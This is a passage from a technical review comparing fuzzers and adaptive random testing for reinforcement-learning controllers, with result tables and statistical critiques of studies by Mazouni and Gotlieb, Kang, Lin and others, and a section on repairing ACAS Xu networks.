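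They then tested 20 combinations of K, the number of curves in each mixture, and γ, the weight of new data when the mixtures are updated. K ranged from 6 to 14. No combination was best on every task, and most differences were insignificant. Smaller values seemed to help slightly on some tasks, for example K = 8 with γ = 0.05 on ACAS Xu, and K = 6 with γ = 0.05 in CARLA and navigation.

This makes it unlikely that the original settings were an unlucky choice. But all the combinations use the same product of ratios, so the study gives little evidence about how well the mixtures would work with a different formula.

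### The Lunar Lander failure map

Lunar Lander was the only task on which neither fuzzer beat random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb first suspected that the failures were spread evenly over the possible starts, which would leave no pattern to guide a search. They could check this thoroughly because the landscape was the same in every test and a test case had only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start.

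The replication ran the controller from four million evenly spaced starts, with each force between −1,000 and 1,000. At a failure rate of 0.5%, about 20,000 of these runs would have failed. The resulting map shows that failures were much denser in some regions, such as the lower right corner. A good search should have concentrated its tests in those regions.

The seeds were probably not too far away, since a thousand random starts cover this square fairly densely and several would normally be near any sizeable cluster of failures. The fuzzers had more trouble recognising those seeds. They measure each seed's sensitivity from a single random change, so a seed right next to a failing region can look unremarkable.

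The reward may also have misdirected the fuzzers. Lin and colleagues mapped the rewards for another Lunar Lander controller over a wider range of forces, and its failures were also in the lower right of the map. Many starts near the centre earned low rewards even though the spacecraft landed safely. MDPFuzz concentrated on that central region and needed 616 tests on average to find its first failure, compared with 533 for random testing.

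Mazouni and Gotlieb see the result as a limitation of searching by mutation. However, MAP-Elites also mutates earlier tests, and it found up to 206% more Lunar Lander failures than random testing in the study of fault diversity. The problem may therefore lie more in how these two fuzzers choose and keep their seeds than in mutation itself.

The map is better evidence than the comparison of failure counts. At a failure rate of 0.5%, 5,000 random tests produce about 25 failures, with a standard deviation of about five. If a fuzzer averaged 28, five runs would probably not be enough to distinguish it from random testing. The results rule out a large advantage for the fuzzers on this task, but not a small one.

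### What the original authors could still claim

The replication confirmed that MDPFuzz finds crashes in every controller retested from the original study. It also compared MDPFuzz with random testing, which Pang and colleagues had not done, and the results were mostly in their favour. The plain fuzzer is also largely their design, since it uses their rules for choosing sensitive seeds and keeping starts that lower the reward. Neither study tested mutation without these two rules, so how much they contribute is unclear.

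The original authors could also argue that guidance produces more varied behaviour. Their plots on the MDPFuzz results page show that, after one hour of fuzzing, the state sequences of all five controllers spread more widely with guidance than without. The replicators counted failures and compared where they occurred, but did not measure how many different states each fuzzer reached. Both findings could be true, because unfamiliar behaviour is not necessarily dangerous. However, like the plot in the 2022 paper, these plots show the guidance's own mixture models, so they are weak evidence.

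The replication leaves the original work on repairing and monitoring controllers mostly unaffected. That work used the crashes MDPFuzz found, and a crash from a solvable start is useful whether or not guidance helped find it.

### Two versions under one name

The original code had a separate copy of the fuzzer built into each task, which made the fuzzer hard to apply to new tasks. The replicators released their version as a package, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*, with one fuzzer for all tasks. A tester writes the code that generates starting states, mutates them and runs the controller. The tester can then choose between guided fuzzing, unguided fuzzing and random testing.

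Later studies have used the name MDPFuzz for both kinds of fuzzer. Lin and colleagues kept the guidance on every task except Humanoid. They cite the replication as showing that the guidance is effective but slow, although the replication showed only that it is slow.

Kang and colleagues cite the replication correctly and used an "updated version" of MDPFuzz because of it. They do not say whether this version uses guidance, but its speed suggests that it does not. It took about 0.12 seconds per walking test, including the simulation, whereas He and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds for the analysis alone with guidance. Faster hardware is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the "MDPFuzz" in Kang and colleagues' comparison is probably close to the plain fuzzer that the original study reported as inferior.

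## Six methods under one protocol, 2026

Developers of new fuzzers had usually chosen which methods to compare theirs with, and they often left out random testing. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a comparison of six methods on the same tasks and computer: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model, SeqDivFuzz, the quality-diversity search of Mazouni and colleagues, and random testing. Each method had five 12-hour runs per task.

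The tasks were Mountain Car, walking, and driving in CARLA. The researchers chose controllers that rarely fail on random starts, because weak controllers could hide the differences between the methods. The failure rates were 1.1% for Mountain Car, 1.6% for walking and 7.2% for driving. The fuzzers began with 10,000 seeds on Mountain Car, 1,000 on walking and 100 on driving.

A start in Mountain Car has only two numbers, the car's position and velocity. Kang and colleagues let the fuzzers change only the position, to avoid starts they considered impossible, such as standing still at the bottom of the valley. But in the standard version of the task, every episode begins near the bottom with the car at rest, and trained controllers regularly get out. Because there are so few numbers to vary, thousands of failing starts must lie very close together, which makes the crash total for this task a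 poor measure of the number of faults.

### Crash counts and their spread

The table gives the average number of crashes per run, with the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The shares are the percentages of all tests that ended in a crash.

| Method | Mountain Car crashes | Walking crashes | Share of walking tests | Driving crashes | Share of driving tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
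| MDPFuzz | 5,861 ± 2% | 11,945 ± 9% | 3.32% | 291 ± 55% | 15.2% |
| Random testing | 5,731 ± 3% | 8,026 ± 1% | 1.81% | 157 ± 5% | 6.6% |
| Quality diversity | 5,455 ± 2% | 7,330 ± 3% | 5.56% | 195 ± 68% | 9.0% |
| G-Model | 1,210 ± 3% | 1,050 ± 5% | 1.04% | 188 ± 9% | 7.9% |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 ± 2% | 1,000 ± 0% | 1.14% | 140 ± 42% | 6.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 ± 4% | 97 ± 7% | 1.32% | 77 ± 67% | 3.8% |

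MDPFuzz found the most crashes on average on all three tasks, but its lead over random testing is clear only on walking, where it found 3,919 more crashes, about eight times the standard error of the difference. On Mountain Car it led by 130 crashes, or 2%, about one and a half standard errors. On driving it led by 134 crashes, a little under two standard errors, because the runs varied widely. If the driving totals are normally distributed, roughly one MDPFuzz run in five would find fewer crashes than the average random run.

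Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's advantage over every other method is statistically significant. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares runs in pairs, with a threshold of 0.05. With only the five pairs from one task, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, so their test must have combined runs from different tasks. The result therefore doesn't show that MDPFuzz is better on each task.

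G-Model gave the most reliable improvement over random testing on the driving task. It found only 31 more crashes, but its results varied so little between runs that the difference is about three and a half standard errors. The quality-diversity search averaged slightly more crashes than G-Model and ranked second, which Kang and colleagues cite as evidence that guidance matters more on complex tasks. But its results had a spread of 68%, so its lead over random testing could easily be chance.

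The number of driving tests that MDPFuzz completed also varied by 33% between runs, compared with less than 4% for every other method. Kang and colleagues don't explain why. Something other than the search, such as simulator problems in one or two runs, may have contributed to the spread in MDPFuzz's crash totals.

### Which MDPFuzz won

Kang and colleagues don't state whether their MDPFuzz used coverage guidance, but its speed and their description of it suggest that it didn't. They call the tool lightweight and contrast it with SeqDivFuzz, which spends a lot of time computing coverage. Their discussion of MDPFuzz's weaknesses mentions its preference for sensitive seeds, which may trap it in one area, but not its density model.

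If the guidance was off, the win came from picking sensitive seeds and keeping starts that lower the reward. Even if it was on, the study couldn't show that it helped, because it didn't test a version without it.

The 2026 results also give some evidence that fuzzing works on the walker. MDPFuzz's share of falls was 3.32%, compared with 1.81% for random testing. Its share in 2022 was 1.9%, barely above the 2026 figure for random testing, but the two studies used different set-ups, and only the later one checked the falls with a second controller.

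### Faster tests or better tests

MDPFuzz found more crashes than random testing because each of its tests was more likely to cause one. It ran 29% fewer tests on Mountain Car, 19% fewer on walking and 20% fewer on driving. Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to its speed, but that can't explain its lead over random testing, which was faster.

On the walking task, MDPFuzz found more crashes than the quality-diversity search because it ran tests faster. It completed 359,301 tests, compared with 131,919 for the quality-diversity search, which had the highest crash rate, 5.56%. If every method had stopped after 100,000 tests and the crash rates had stayed the same, the quality-diversity search would have found the most crashes, about 5,560, compared with 3,320 for MDPFuzz and 1,810 for random testing.

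CureFuzz, G-Model and SeqDivFuzz ran fewer walking tests than random testing, and a smaller share of their tests ended in a fall. Making them faster would therefore not have been enough to beat random testing. CureFuzz did much better in the study by He and colleagues, where it found five times as many falls as MDPFuzz. Judging by the speed of those earlier tests, roughly 8% of CureFuzz's walking tests must have ended in a fall, compared with 1.14% in 2026.

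Part of the explanation may be that CureFuzz ran out of seeds. Both CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz remove seeds from the pool, and they had none left to mutate within four hours on Mountain Car and eight hours on walking. MDPFuzz lets its pool grow, so it could continue for the full 12 hours.

CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 walking crashes in each of its five runs, the same as the number of seeds it started with. Totals from a search that involves chance would normally vary slightly, so the size of the seed pool probably limited the result. The limit can't be one crash per seed on every task, though, because CureFuzz found 140 driving crashes from 100 seeds. A tester could have loaded new seeds whenever the pool was empty. At a rate of 1,000 crashes in at most eight hours, CureFuzz would then have found at least 1,500 in 12 hours, still far fewer than random testing found.

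The early stop also makes the two tools look slower than they were. Dividing the full 12 hours by the number of walking tests gives 0.49 seconds per test for CureFuzz and 5.8 for SeqDivFuzz. If they stopped after eight hours, they took at most 0.33 and 3.9 seconds per test.

It also affects the study's measure of efficiency. Kang and colleagues plot the number of crashes found against time and calculate the area under the curve, so that early crashes count for more. Random testing finds crashes in the walking task at a steady rate, so its area should be about 8,026 × 12 / 2, or 48,156 crash-hours, which is close to the reported 48,439. CureFuzz has an area of only 1,474. If its curve had stayed at 1,000 crashes for the last four hours, those hours alone would have added 4,000 crash-hours. The calculation must have ended when the tool did, which penalises a tool for finding its crashes quickly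 and then stopping.

A second efficiency measure is the average number of mutations needed to reach each crash. On Mountain Car it is about one for MDPFuzz, although the tool ran 76 tests for every crash it found. The measure therefore seems to count only the mutations on the path from a seed to a crash. It shows how close the crashes were to the original seeds, but is a poor guide to how much testing it took to find them.

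### Checking crashes with a second controller

The crash totals include only crashes from starts that the reference controller completed. For each task, Kang and colleagues chose as the reference the controller with the lowest failure rate on random starts. For driving, that was CaRL, which failed on 2.5% of them. Some of those starts may be impossible for any driver, but others may just be too hard for CaRL. If Roach, the tested controller, crashes from one of the latter, the totals omit a real fault.

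How often this happens depends on whether the two drivers fail from the same starts. Out of 1,000 random starts, Roach fails on about 72 and CaRL on about 25. If their failures are unrelated, they share about two starts, and the check discards 3% of Roach's crashes. If CaRL fails only where Roach does, the check discards 25 of the 72, or 35%. The actual share is probably in between, since heavy traffic is difficult for both.

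These limits apply only to random starts. A fuzzer looks for difficult starts, so the check may discard a larger share of its crashes. The fuzzer best at finding the hardest solvable cases would lose the most crashes. Kang and colleagues don't report how many crashes they discarded for each method. Those numbers would show whether the check changed the ranking.

Using several reference controllers, as Betten and colleagues do, would reduce the number of real faults lost.

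### Other ways to show that a crash was avoidable

A tester without a better controller can use the tested controller's own successes to identify avoidable failures. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compares pairs of starts in which one is easier than the other. Start t is a relaxation of start s if, whenever some controller can succeed from s, some controller can also succeed from t. If the tested controller succeeds from s but fails from t, some controller can succeed from t, so the failure was avoidable.

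One task is a two-lane highway where the controller must avoid other cars. Removing a car ahead makes the situation easier, because the same driving decisions still work. If the controller gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, it has made a mistake. For each failure, the method tries up to 500 slightly harder versions to find one the controller passes. The changes have to be small, since a controller that fails the easy version is unlikely to pass a much harder one.

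The highway task is simple enough to calculate exactly which failures were avoidable. With the random events held fixed, there were about 80 avoidable failures on average, and the method identified 71. The method needs no second controller, and it never flags an impossible start, provided the easier version really is easier. It misses the failures of a controller that fails consistently, because there is no success on a harder version to compare them with.

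Eniser and colleagues also tested a lunar lander and a walker, and made the walker's task easier by smoothing the ground. For the lander, a separate search showed that at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have given at least twice the real number. The unavoidable share would probably be lower for ordinary starts, because the test states came from running the simulation for up to 25 steps, often with random actions, and the spacecraft may already have been falling too fast when the controller took over.

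The same idea would also work for the walker's courses of 15 ground types. If the walker completes a course with a stump in it but falls when flat ground replaces the stump, the fall was avoidable. The tester would have to keep the sizes of the other obstacles fixed.

In CARLA the comparison would be much slower. When random events can't be held fixed, Eniser and colleagues run the controller 50 times from each start and compare how often it fails. At about 18 seconds per run, each start would take 15 minutes, and trying all 500 harder versions would take more than five days.

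Another option is to search directly for a way to avoid the crash. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) searches for a sequence of actions that solves the task. Whenever the search reaches a dead end, it backtracks to an earlier state, which marks a situation where a wrong action is dangerous. The tests then check whether the controller can escape from situations near these states. A successful sequence proves that the task can be solved from its starting state, at least when the simulator is deterministic. Kang and colleagues left this method and a fuzzer called AgentFuzz out of their comparison because of missing code or difficulties in reproducing results.

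Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, identify the decision that made the failure unavoidable. They call a state safe if some controller could avoid failure from there, whatever chance events follow. A fault is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one.

In one of the tasks, a truck drives along a line of cells and must not pass the end. Suppose it moves three cells per step, can slow down by one cell per step, and has four cells left. If it brakes now, it moves two cells, then one, and stops in time. If it keeps its speed, it has one cell left, and even with full braking it moves two cells in the next step and leaves the line. Keeping its speed is therefore the wrong decision, but the truck is still on the line afterward, and a crash oracle would report only the next step, when it drives off.

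Jain and colleagues find such decisions by working backwards along the failing run and searching at each state for a safe alternative. Their best-performing search found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and nearly always just one. It can also prove that a failure was unavoidable, which a second controller's crash does not prove.

Searching for a safe alternative controller requires a model that lists every possible outcome of every action, which CARLA does not provide. The tasks must also be small enough to search. The method's benchmarks include block stacking, sliding puzzles and balancing a pole. A limited version of the search lets the alternative controller depart from the tested one only once or twice per run. This version would be easier to adapt to other simulators, but failing to find a safe alternative would then be very weak evidence that none exists.

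### Clusters as a measure of diversity

Kang and colleagues measure diversity by grouping each tool's crashes into clusters. They do this once for the starts (input diversity) and once for the recorded behaviour (output diversity). These are the average numbers of clusters per run:

| Method | Walking, starts | Walking, behaviour | Driving, starts | Driving, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
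| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Quality diversity | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

On Mountain Car, every method has exactly 2.0 clusters of behaviour, so that task can't distinguish between the methods. Two is probably the lowest possible score, because the researchers choose the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient. This compares how close each crash is to its own cluster and to the next nearest one, so it needs at least two clusters. A score of 2.0 may therefore mean that the crashes form no clear groups.

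According to the study's text, SeqDivFuzz found the most diverse behaviour on walking, with a score of 8. In the results table, however, 8.0 is its score for starts, and its behaviour score is 2.0, the joint lowest. The paper's later discussion is consistent with the table, describing the tool's inputs as diverse but not its outputs. The walking results therefore don't support the abstract's claim that SeqDivFuzz excels at finding diverse crash behaviour. On driving, it comes second to G-Model, with a spread of 58%.

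SeqDivFuzz doesn't come out ahead in the study's own significance tests either. No two of the six methods differ significantly in the diversity of starts. In the diversity of behaviour, the top group is the quality-diversity search, random testing and G-Model.

The number of clusters is also a doubtful measure of how widely a tool searches. Random testing spreads its starts as evenly as possible, but it gets the minimum score for starts on all three tasks because evenly spread points have no gaps to separate them into clusters. A fuzzer that makes 20 near-copies of each of ten failing starts would produce ten clusters and a high score. The 12 clusters that CureFuzz found on driving could mean that it searched widely or only that it kept mutating a dozen seeds.

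The behaviour scores are easier to interpret, because different kinds of crash may really form separate groups. MDPFuzz found the most driving crashes but had only two clusters of behaviour in every run, and Kang and colleagues conclude that its crashes are very similar. That similarity would also fit its uneven totals, since a run that happens to find one productive seed could yield hundreds of versions of the same crash.

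The researchers found almost no overlap between the failing starts of different methods, so they recommend combining tools. However, even two tools that search the same area can be expected to overlap little. If MDPFuzz and random testing had each drawn their crashes at random from the estimated 19 million failing walking courses, they would share only about five. The behaviour scores on driving are better evidence for combining tools, because MDPFuzz and G-Model differ there in both the number and variety of their crashes.

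### Gimitest and shared test code

To compare the methods, Kang and colleagues had to get five separate programs to work on the same tasks. They used the developers' own code where they could, and they complain that many fuzzers are so closely tied to particular environments that moving them to a new task takes substantial redesign.

*Gimitest* describes an open-source tool meant to reduce this work. Most reinforcement-learning simulators have two basic commands, one that resets the environment to a starting state and one that carries out an action. Gimitest wraps both commands and runs the tester's code before and after each. A fuzzer can set the starting state just after a reset, and an oracle can check for a crash after every step. The wrapper can also add noise to what the controller observes or record the episode. The tool works with Gymnasium and PettingZoo, a similar library for tasks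 with several agents.

In a demonstration on Lunar Lander, the developers used this wrapper to run random testing, an evolutionary search and MDPFuzz without coverage guidance. The two searches found particular clusters of failures. Random testing showed that the controller was especially unsafe when the initial force pushed the spacecraft down and to the right. The same region stood out in the replication's map of four million starts.

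Separating the fuzzer from the task makes faults easier to find. In the original MDPFuzz code, a mistake in the navigation task's copy of the fuzzer could go unnoticed while the other copies worked. The same mistake in a shared fuzzer would affect every task and would more likely be noticed.

With Gimitest, the tester still has to decide what counts as a crash, how to mutate a starting state and how long to search, so two teams using it could get results as hard to compare as before. Its developers have not yet studied simulators such as CARLA, and the tool can't run tests in parallel. Parallel runs would help most on the driving task, where a 12-hour campaign covers only about 2,000 tests.

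## Controllers that rarely fail, 2026

Kang and colleagues tested controllers that failed on 1.1% to 7.2% of random starts, so random testing needed at most about 90 tests on average to find the first failure. Lin and colleagues tested much more reliable controllers on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Mountain Car and Humanoid, a simulated robot with arms and legs. They accepted a controller only if it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. They then recorded each method's F-measure, the number of tests it needed to find the first failure.

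### Rewards without near misses

In Cart Pole, a run fails if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart moves too far from the centre. The reward is the number of steps the run lasts, up to 500. A controller that lets the pole tilt to 11.9° before recovering therefore earns the same reward as one that holds it upright throughout.

This gives MDPFuzz almost no information to guide its search. It keeps new starts that receive less reward than their seed, but all passing starts receive 500. It also favors sensitive seeds, but if a seed and its slightly changed copy both pass, the sensitivity is |500 − 500| = 0. A passing seed has nonzero sensitivity only if the small change makes it fail, and such seeds become rarer as failures do.

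In Mountain Car, the car loses one point per step and fails if it has not reached the flag after 200 steps. A run that takes 190 steps earns −190, which is close to a failure. Low-reward starts surround the failing ones, so a search that follows low rewards moves towards the failures. Reward can therefore guide a search well even when failures are rare, provided that it varies between passing runs and falls towards the failures. On Lunar Lander, reward varies, but following low rewards leads the search towards safe starts in the centre. On Humanoid, some failing starts have high-reward neighbours.

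### Even spread, starting with the hardest cases

Lin and colleagues propose Prior Random Testing (PRT), which ignores the reward. It spreads tests evenly over the possible starting states, beginning with those where the tester expects the task to be hardest.

Suppose a test case is a single number between 0 and 1, and PRT has already tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap is 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest earlier test. The end of the range, 1, is farther from its nearest earlier test, 0.7, at a distance of 0.3, so PRT tries 1 next. It then tries 0.5, and after that 0.85.

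The ends come early because a point there has a neighbour on only one side. This suits Cart Pole, where the hardest starts have the cart far from the centre and already moving. In Mountain Car, the expected hardest start is in the middle of both ranges, with the car standing still near the bottom of the valley. PRT then generates its tests as usual and moves them with a mapping. For a range from 0 to 1, this is

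F(t) = 0.5 − t if t ≤ 0.5, and 1.5 − t if t > 0.5

so 1 becomes 0.5 and 0.9 becomes 0.6. The tests stay evenly spread, but the early ones are now in the middle.

PRT also adds some randomness to where each test lands, and a confidence setting λ controls how close the tests are to the chosen point. With λ = 1, PRT picks any point in the gap with equal probability. With λ = 20, the value used in the study, about 89% of tests land within a tenth of the distance from the chosen point to the edge of the gap.

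Finding the emptiest spot is much harder when a test case has many numbers, so PRT chooses them one at a time. It starts with the number that has the widest gap relative to its range and chooses a value for it. It then considers only earlier tests close to that value and repeats the procedure for the remaining numbers.

### Tests needed to find the first failure

Lin and colleagues ran each method 20 times per task. The table shows the average number of tests up to the first failure:

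| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 random tests | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Expected cost of random testing, 1/p | 442 | 610 | 1,786 | 893 |
| Random testing, measured | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
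| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

PRT needed the fewest tests on every task except Mountain Car, where MDPFuzz needed about a fifth as many as PRT. The hint for that task was slightly wrong. Lin and colleagues named −0.5 as the hardest position, but the failures were near −0.3.

An average over 20 runs of random testing has a standard error of about 22%, so the measured numbers of tests on the first three tasks agree well with the expected number, 1/p. On Humanoid, random testing took 41% more tests than expected, a difference of nearly two standard errors. This was probably bad luck, and it exaggerates PRT's advantage. PRT took 58% fewer tests than random testing did in the experiment, but only 41% fewer than 1/p.

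Humanoid is also the task where PRT's lead is least certain, because its advantage over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites was not statistically significant. Its worst run was still much better than theirs, at 1,461 tests compared with 7,858 for CureFuzz and 7,992 for MAP-Elites.

Some of the other methods' results may reflect how they were set up. G-Model's generator did not converge during training and produced starts outside the allowed range, which the researchers moved to the nearest edge of that range. The edges are a poor place to look for violations in Mountain Car, where 19 of G-Model's 20 runs found none in 100,000 tests. The researchers took CureFuzz's settings from its code, including a weight of only 0.01 on novelty. If the code uses the published energy formula, raising a seed's novelty from 0.2 to 2 increases the novelty term by less than 2%, so novelty hardly affected which seeds CureFuzz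 chose.

### The 2,000 tests before the count

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz each received 2,000 passing starts before Lin and colleagues began counting. Collecting that many passing starts at random would find about 4.5 failures on Cart Pole, 3.3 on Lunar Lander, 2.2 on Humanoid and 1.1 on Mountain Car, so a tester who wanted only one failure would usually have found it before the fuzzing began.

The result on Mountain Car would change if the count included the preparation and stopped at the first failure. MDPFuzz would then have needed about 1,230 tests on average, almost three times as many as PRT. The reported times, 4.7 seconds for MDPFuzz and 2.2 for PRT, must also leave out the preparation, because 2,000 runs alone take about nine seconds at the speed of random testing.

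The passing starts may even have slowed the fuzzers on Cart Pole. An uninformative reward explains why the fuzzers did not beat random testing, but not why they needed more than four times as many tests. Because mutations are small, the fuzzers mostly tested starts close to ones that had already passed. If failures are clustered, those starts are less likely to fail than random ones.

### How much the hint contributes

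Software testers used the same reasoning long before PRT. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) describes a family of methods that place each new test far from earlier passing ones. The original version generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all previous tests. On most of 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, it found a failure with 30–50% fewer tests than random testing.

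Spreading tests evenly can't do much better than random testing. Suppose the failures form one block that fills a share p of the possible starts, and the tester knows the block's size and shape but not its location. The best strategy is to test a regular grid of about 1/p points, one of which must hit the block. This takes about 1/(2p) tests on average. Chen and colleagues report a proof that, without information about where the failures are, no strategy can cut the number of tests that random testing needs by more than half.

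On Cart Pole, PRT needed 63 tests, well below the limit of half of 1/p, which is 221. It also beat the limit on Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, so the hint must have contributed on all three tasks. On Humanoid, its 41% saving relative to 1/p is within the limit. The hint is plausible there because a start with all 47 values at their extremes is about 1.7 times as far from the standing pose as a typical random start, but there are about 140 trillion such starts. Lin and colleagues did not run PRT with a wrong hint, which would have shown how much one slows the search.

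Arcuri and Briand (2011) argue in *Adaptive random testing*, based on 3,727 altered programs and nearly ten trillion tests, that calculating distances between tests takes more time than it saves. This objection is weaker for controllers, because simulating an episode takes longer than running a small program. PRT and random testing both took about 0.03 seconds per Cart Pole test. But PRT's calculations grow with the square of the number of tests, so they could slow down a campaign of half a million navigation tests.

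### Blocks, strips and points

*A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) describes three shapes that failing inputs can form. A block is a compact region, a strip is long and narrow, and points are isolated failures or tiny regions scattered over the whole range. Earlier researchers thought blocks and strips were more common than points in ordinary programs.

To see which shapes occur with learned controllers, Lin and colleagues used different algorithms to train three controllers each for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, and ran up to 100,000 PRT tests on each. They found blocks where their hints suggested, and these appeared across the training algorithms, which supports the idea that the task itself makes certain starts difficult. They also found scattered points elsewhere. They did not try to map Humanoid, because even 100,000 tests leave a 47-dimensional space almost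 empty.

PRT suits failures that form blocks, especially when the tester can guess where the blocks are. Once one failure in a block is known, mutation is a good way to find more, so a tester could use PRT to find the first failure and then switch to a fuzzer. However, the fuzzer may stay in that block and miss failures elsewhere. On Cart Pole, MAP-Elites found many failures but missed a group in which the cart was stationary at the left end of its range.

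When failures are isolated points, neither approach helps much. The neighbours of a failing point pass, so mutation finds few further failures, and a start far from earlier passes is no more likely to fail than any other. Finding a failure then takes close to 1/p tests on average, and it is hard to do better than random testing.

### Controller strength and rankings

In the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb, both fuzzers beat random testing on a Cart Pole controller that failed more often than the one Lin and colleagues tested. On the stronger controller, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. On Mountain Car, MDPFuzz's advantage grew when failures were rarer. It found only 2% more crashes than random testing when the controller failed on 1.1% of random starts, but reached its first failure 23 times sooner than random testing when the rate was 0.056%. Rarer failures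 seem to increase both the benefit of a helpful reward and the harm of an uninformative one.

However, the studies also differ in how they counted failures and chose seeds. The earlier ones counted all failures within a fixed budget, which favours methods that find one block and keep testing it. The published MDPFuzz algorithm puts all of its random seeds into the pool, even those that fail. On Cart Pole, failing seeds are among the few with a sensitivity above zero, so the fuzzer picks them often and finds more failures nearby. If a controller fails on 1% of starts, about ten in every thousand random seeds will fail, but Lin and colleagues used only passing seeds. Running the same method with the same kind of seeds on versions of one controller saved at different stages of training would isolate the effect of strength.

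### Naming the hardest starts on the four tasks

Lin and colleagues did not test ACAS Xu, the walker, CARLA or cooperative navigation. They suggest hints for three of these tasks: larger obstacles for the walker, more vehicles for CARLA, and agents that start closer together for cooperative navigation. These are sensible guesses, but PRT needs a hardest value for every number in the test case, and the usual encodings don't provide one.

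In navigation, no single coordinate is hard on its own. If the tester gives the middle of the arena as the hint for every agent, PRT starts all three at the same point, which the validity check rejects. The tester could instead describe a start by one agent's position and the distance and direction from it to each of the other two. The smallest allowed distance would then be a natural hint.

The walker's ground types are only labels, so a tester would have to add obstacle heights and widths to the test case. In CARLA, the 2022 encoding always places 100 vehicles, so a tester can't increase the number. The distance from the tested car to the nearest few vehicles would be a better choice than hundreds of separate coordinates.

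ACAS Xu has suitable numerical inputs, and a slow drone with a fast intruder is an obvious candidate for the hardest case. Bak and Tran's random simulations support this. In the same-altitude near collisions they found, the drone averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. Sampling only drone speeds up to 452 ft/s, the highest among those cases, would roughly triple the rate of near collisions, to about one in 28,000. But it would exclude the near collision their backward search found with the drone at 882 ft/s, whereas PRT would still test higher speeds later.

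The other ACAS Xu inputs are harder to handle. PRT would treat −180° and 180° as opposite ends of the range, as the networks do, although they are the same direction. The smallest distance is the hardest, so a hint could lead PRT directly to unsolvable starts. To avoid this on their own tasks, Lin and colleagues checked that the hardest starts were solvable, and they published second controllers for the three tasks whose ranges they had changed. In Mountain Car, these starts include a car at rest near the bottom of the valley, which Kang and colleagues had excluded as invalid.

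### Learning the hard cases from training

A training log may help testers find the hardest starting conditions when nobody can name them. Uesato and colleagues' predictor, which learned from such a log, needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall by a humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Lin and colleagues' Humanoid controller failed more than 100 times as often, yet PRT needed 525 tests. The two tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that testers should use a good training log when they have one.

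*DreamTest* learns to imitate both the controller and its environment from the log. For each candidate start, it generates several imagined episodes and predicts at every step how likely the episode is to end there and whether that ending would be a failure. If an imagined episode has a 70% chance of ending at a step with a failure score of 0.9, and otherwise ends with a score of 0.1, its total score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The search then runs only the starts that seem most likely to lead to failure in the real simulator.

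With the same number of simulator runs, the best combination of DreamTest and a search algorithm found 29% more new failures than the best competing combination on a parking task, 22% more on a humanoid task and 79% more on a driving task. The parking controller failed on about 1.4% of the starts that the researchers reran from its log, so the parking result does not show how well DreamTest works when failures are as rare as in the study by Lin and colleagues.

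## Using the crashes to repair and monitor controllers, 2022 to 2026

Testers can use a training log to help find crashes, which can then become new training data. Developers continue training the finished controller on the failing episodes, usually mixed with ordinary ones so that it keeps its existing skills. They call this repair, although retraining does not guarantee that the fault is gone.

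Rerunning the same fuzzer and counting the crashes can overstate how much a retrained controller has improved. A fuzzer tends to return to the same kinds of start, and the controller has just been trained on those. The count may drop because the controller became safer, or only because its remaining crashes come from starts that this fuzzer rarely tries.

### Hand-labelled crashes in ACAS Xu

Pang and colleagues retrained the ACAS Xu networks on 13,600 frames from crashes and 13,600 from random encounters. At 100 frames per encounter, the crash frames cover about 136 crashes. The researchers labelled them by hand with actions that would avoid the collision. In a new 12-hour campaign, MDPFuzz found 29 crashes, down from 139 before the retraining. Its totals on this task had a standard deviation of about 13, so chance can't explain the drop.

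On 3,000 random starts that had not led to a crash, the average reward was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after, so the networks probably did not get worse in general. But average reward is a poor measure of rare crashes. Even among the starts that MDPFuzz generated to cause crashes, only 0.08% did so, or two or three in 3,000. If the repair had doubled the crash rate in ordinary encounters, this comparison could easily have missed it.

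He and colleagues followed the same procedure with the crashes from CureFuzz's median run. When they tested the repaired networks with CureFuzz again, it found 55 crashes of four distinct types, which they report as a 73% reduction. That percentage implies about 204 crashes before the repair, which is hard to reconcile with their average of 268 (margin of error 27). Relative to that average, the reduction is 79%, the same as for MDPFuzz.

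Each team evaluated its repair only with the tool that had found the crashes used to make it. He et al. already had MDPFuzz running on these networks, so they could easily have used it as a second check. Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication did not cover repair.

The hand-labelled frames follow the original path to the crash, but a repaired network that turns earlier leaves this path and may reach states nobody labelled. Earlier proofs about the networks, such as those by Katz and colleagues, apply only to the original weights, so they do not cover the retrained networks.

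### Six retrained walkers

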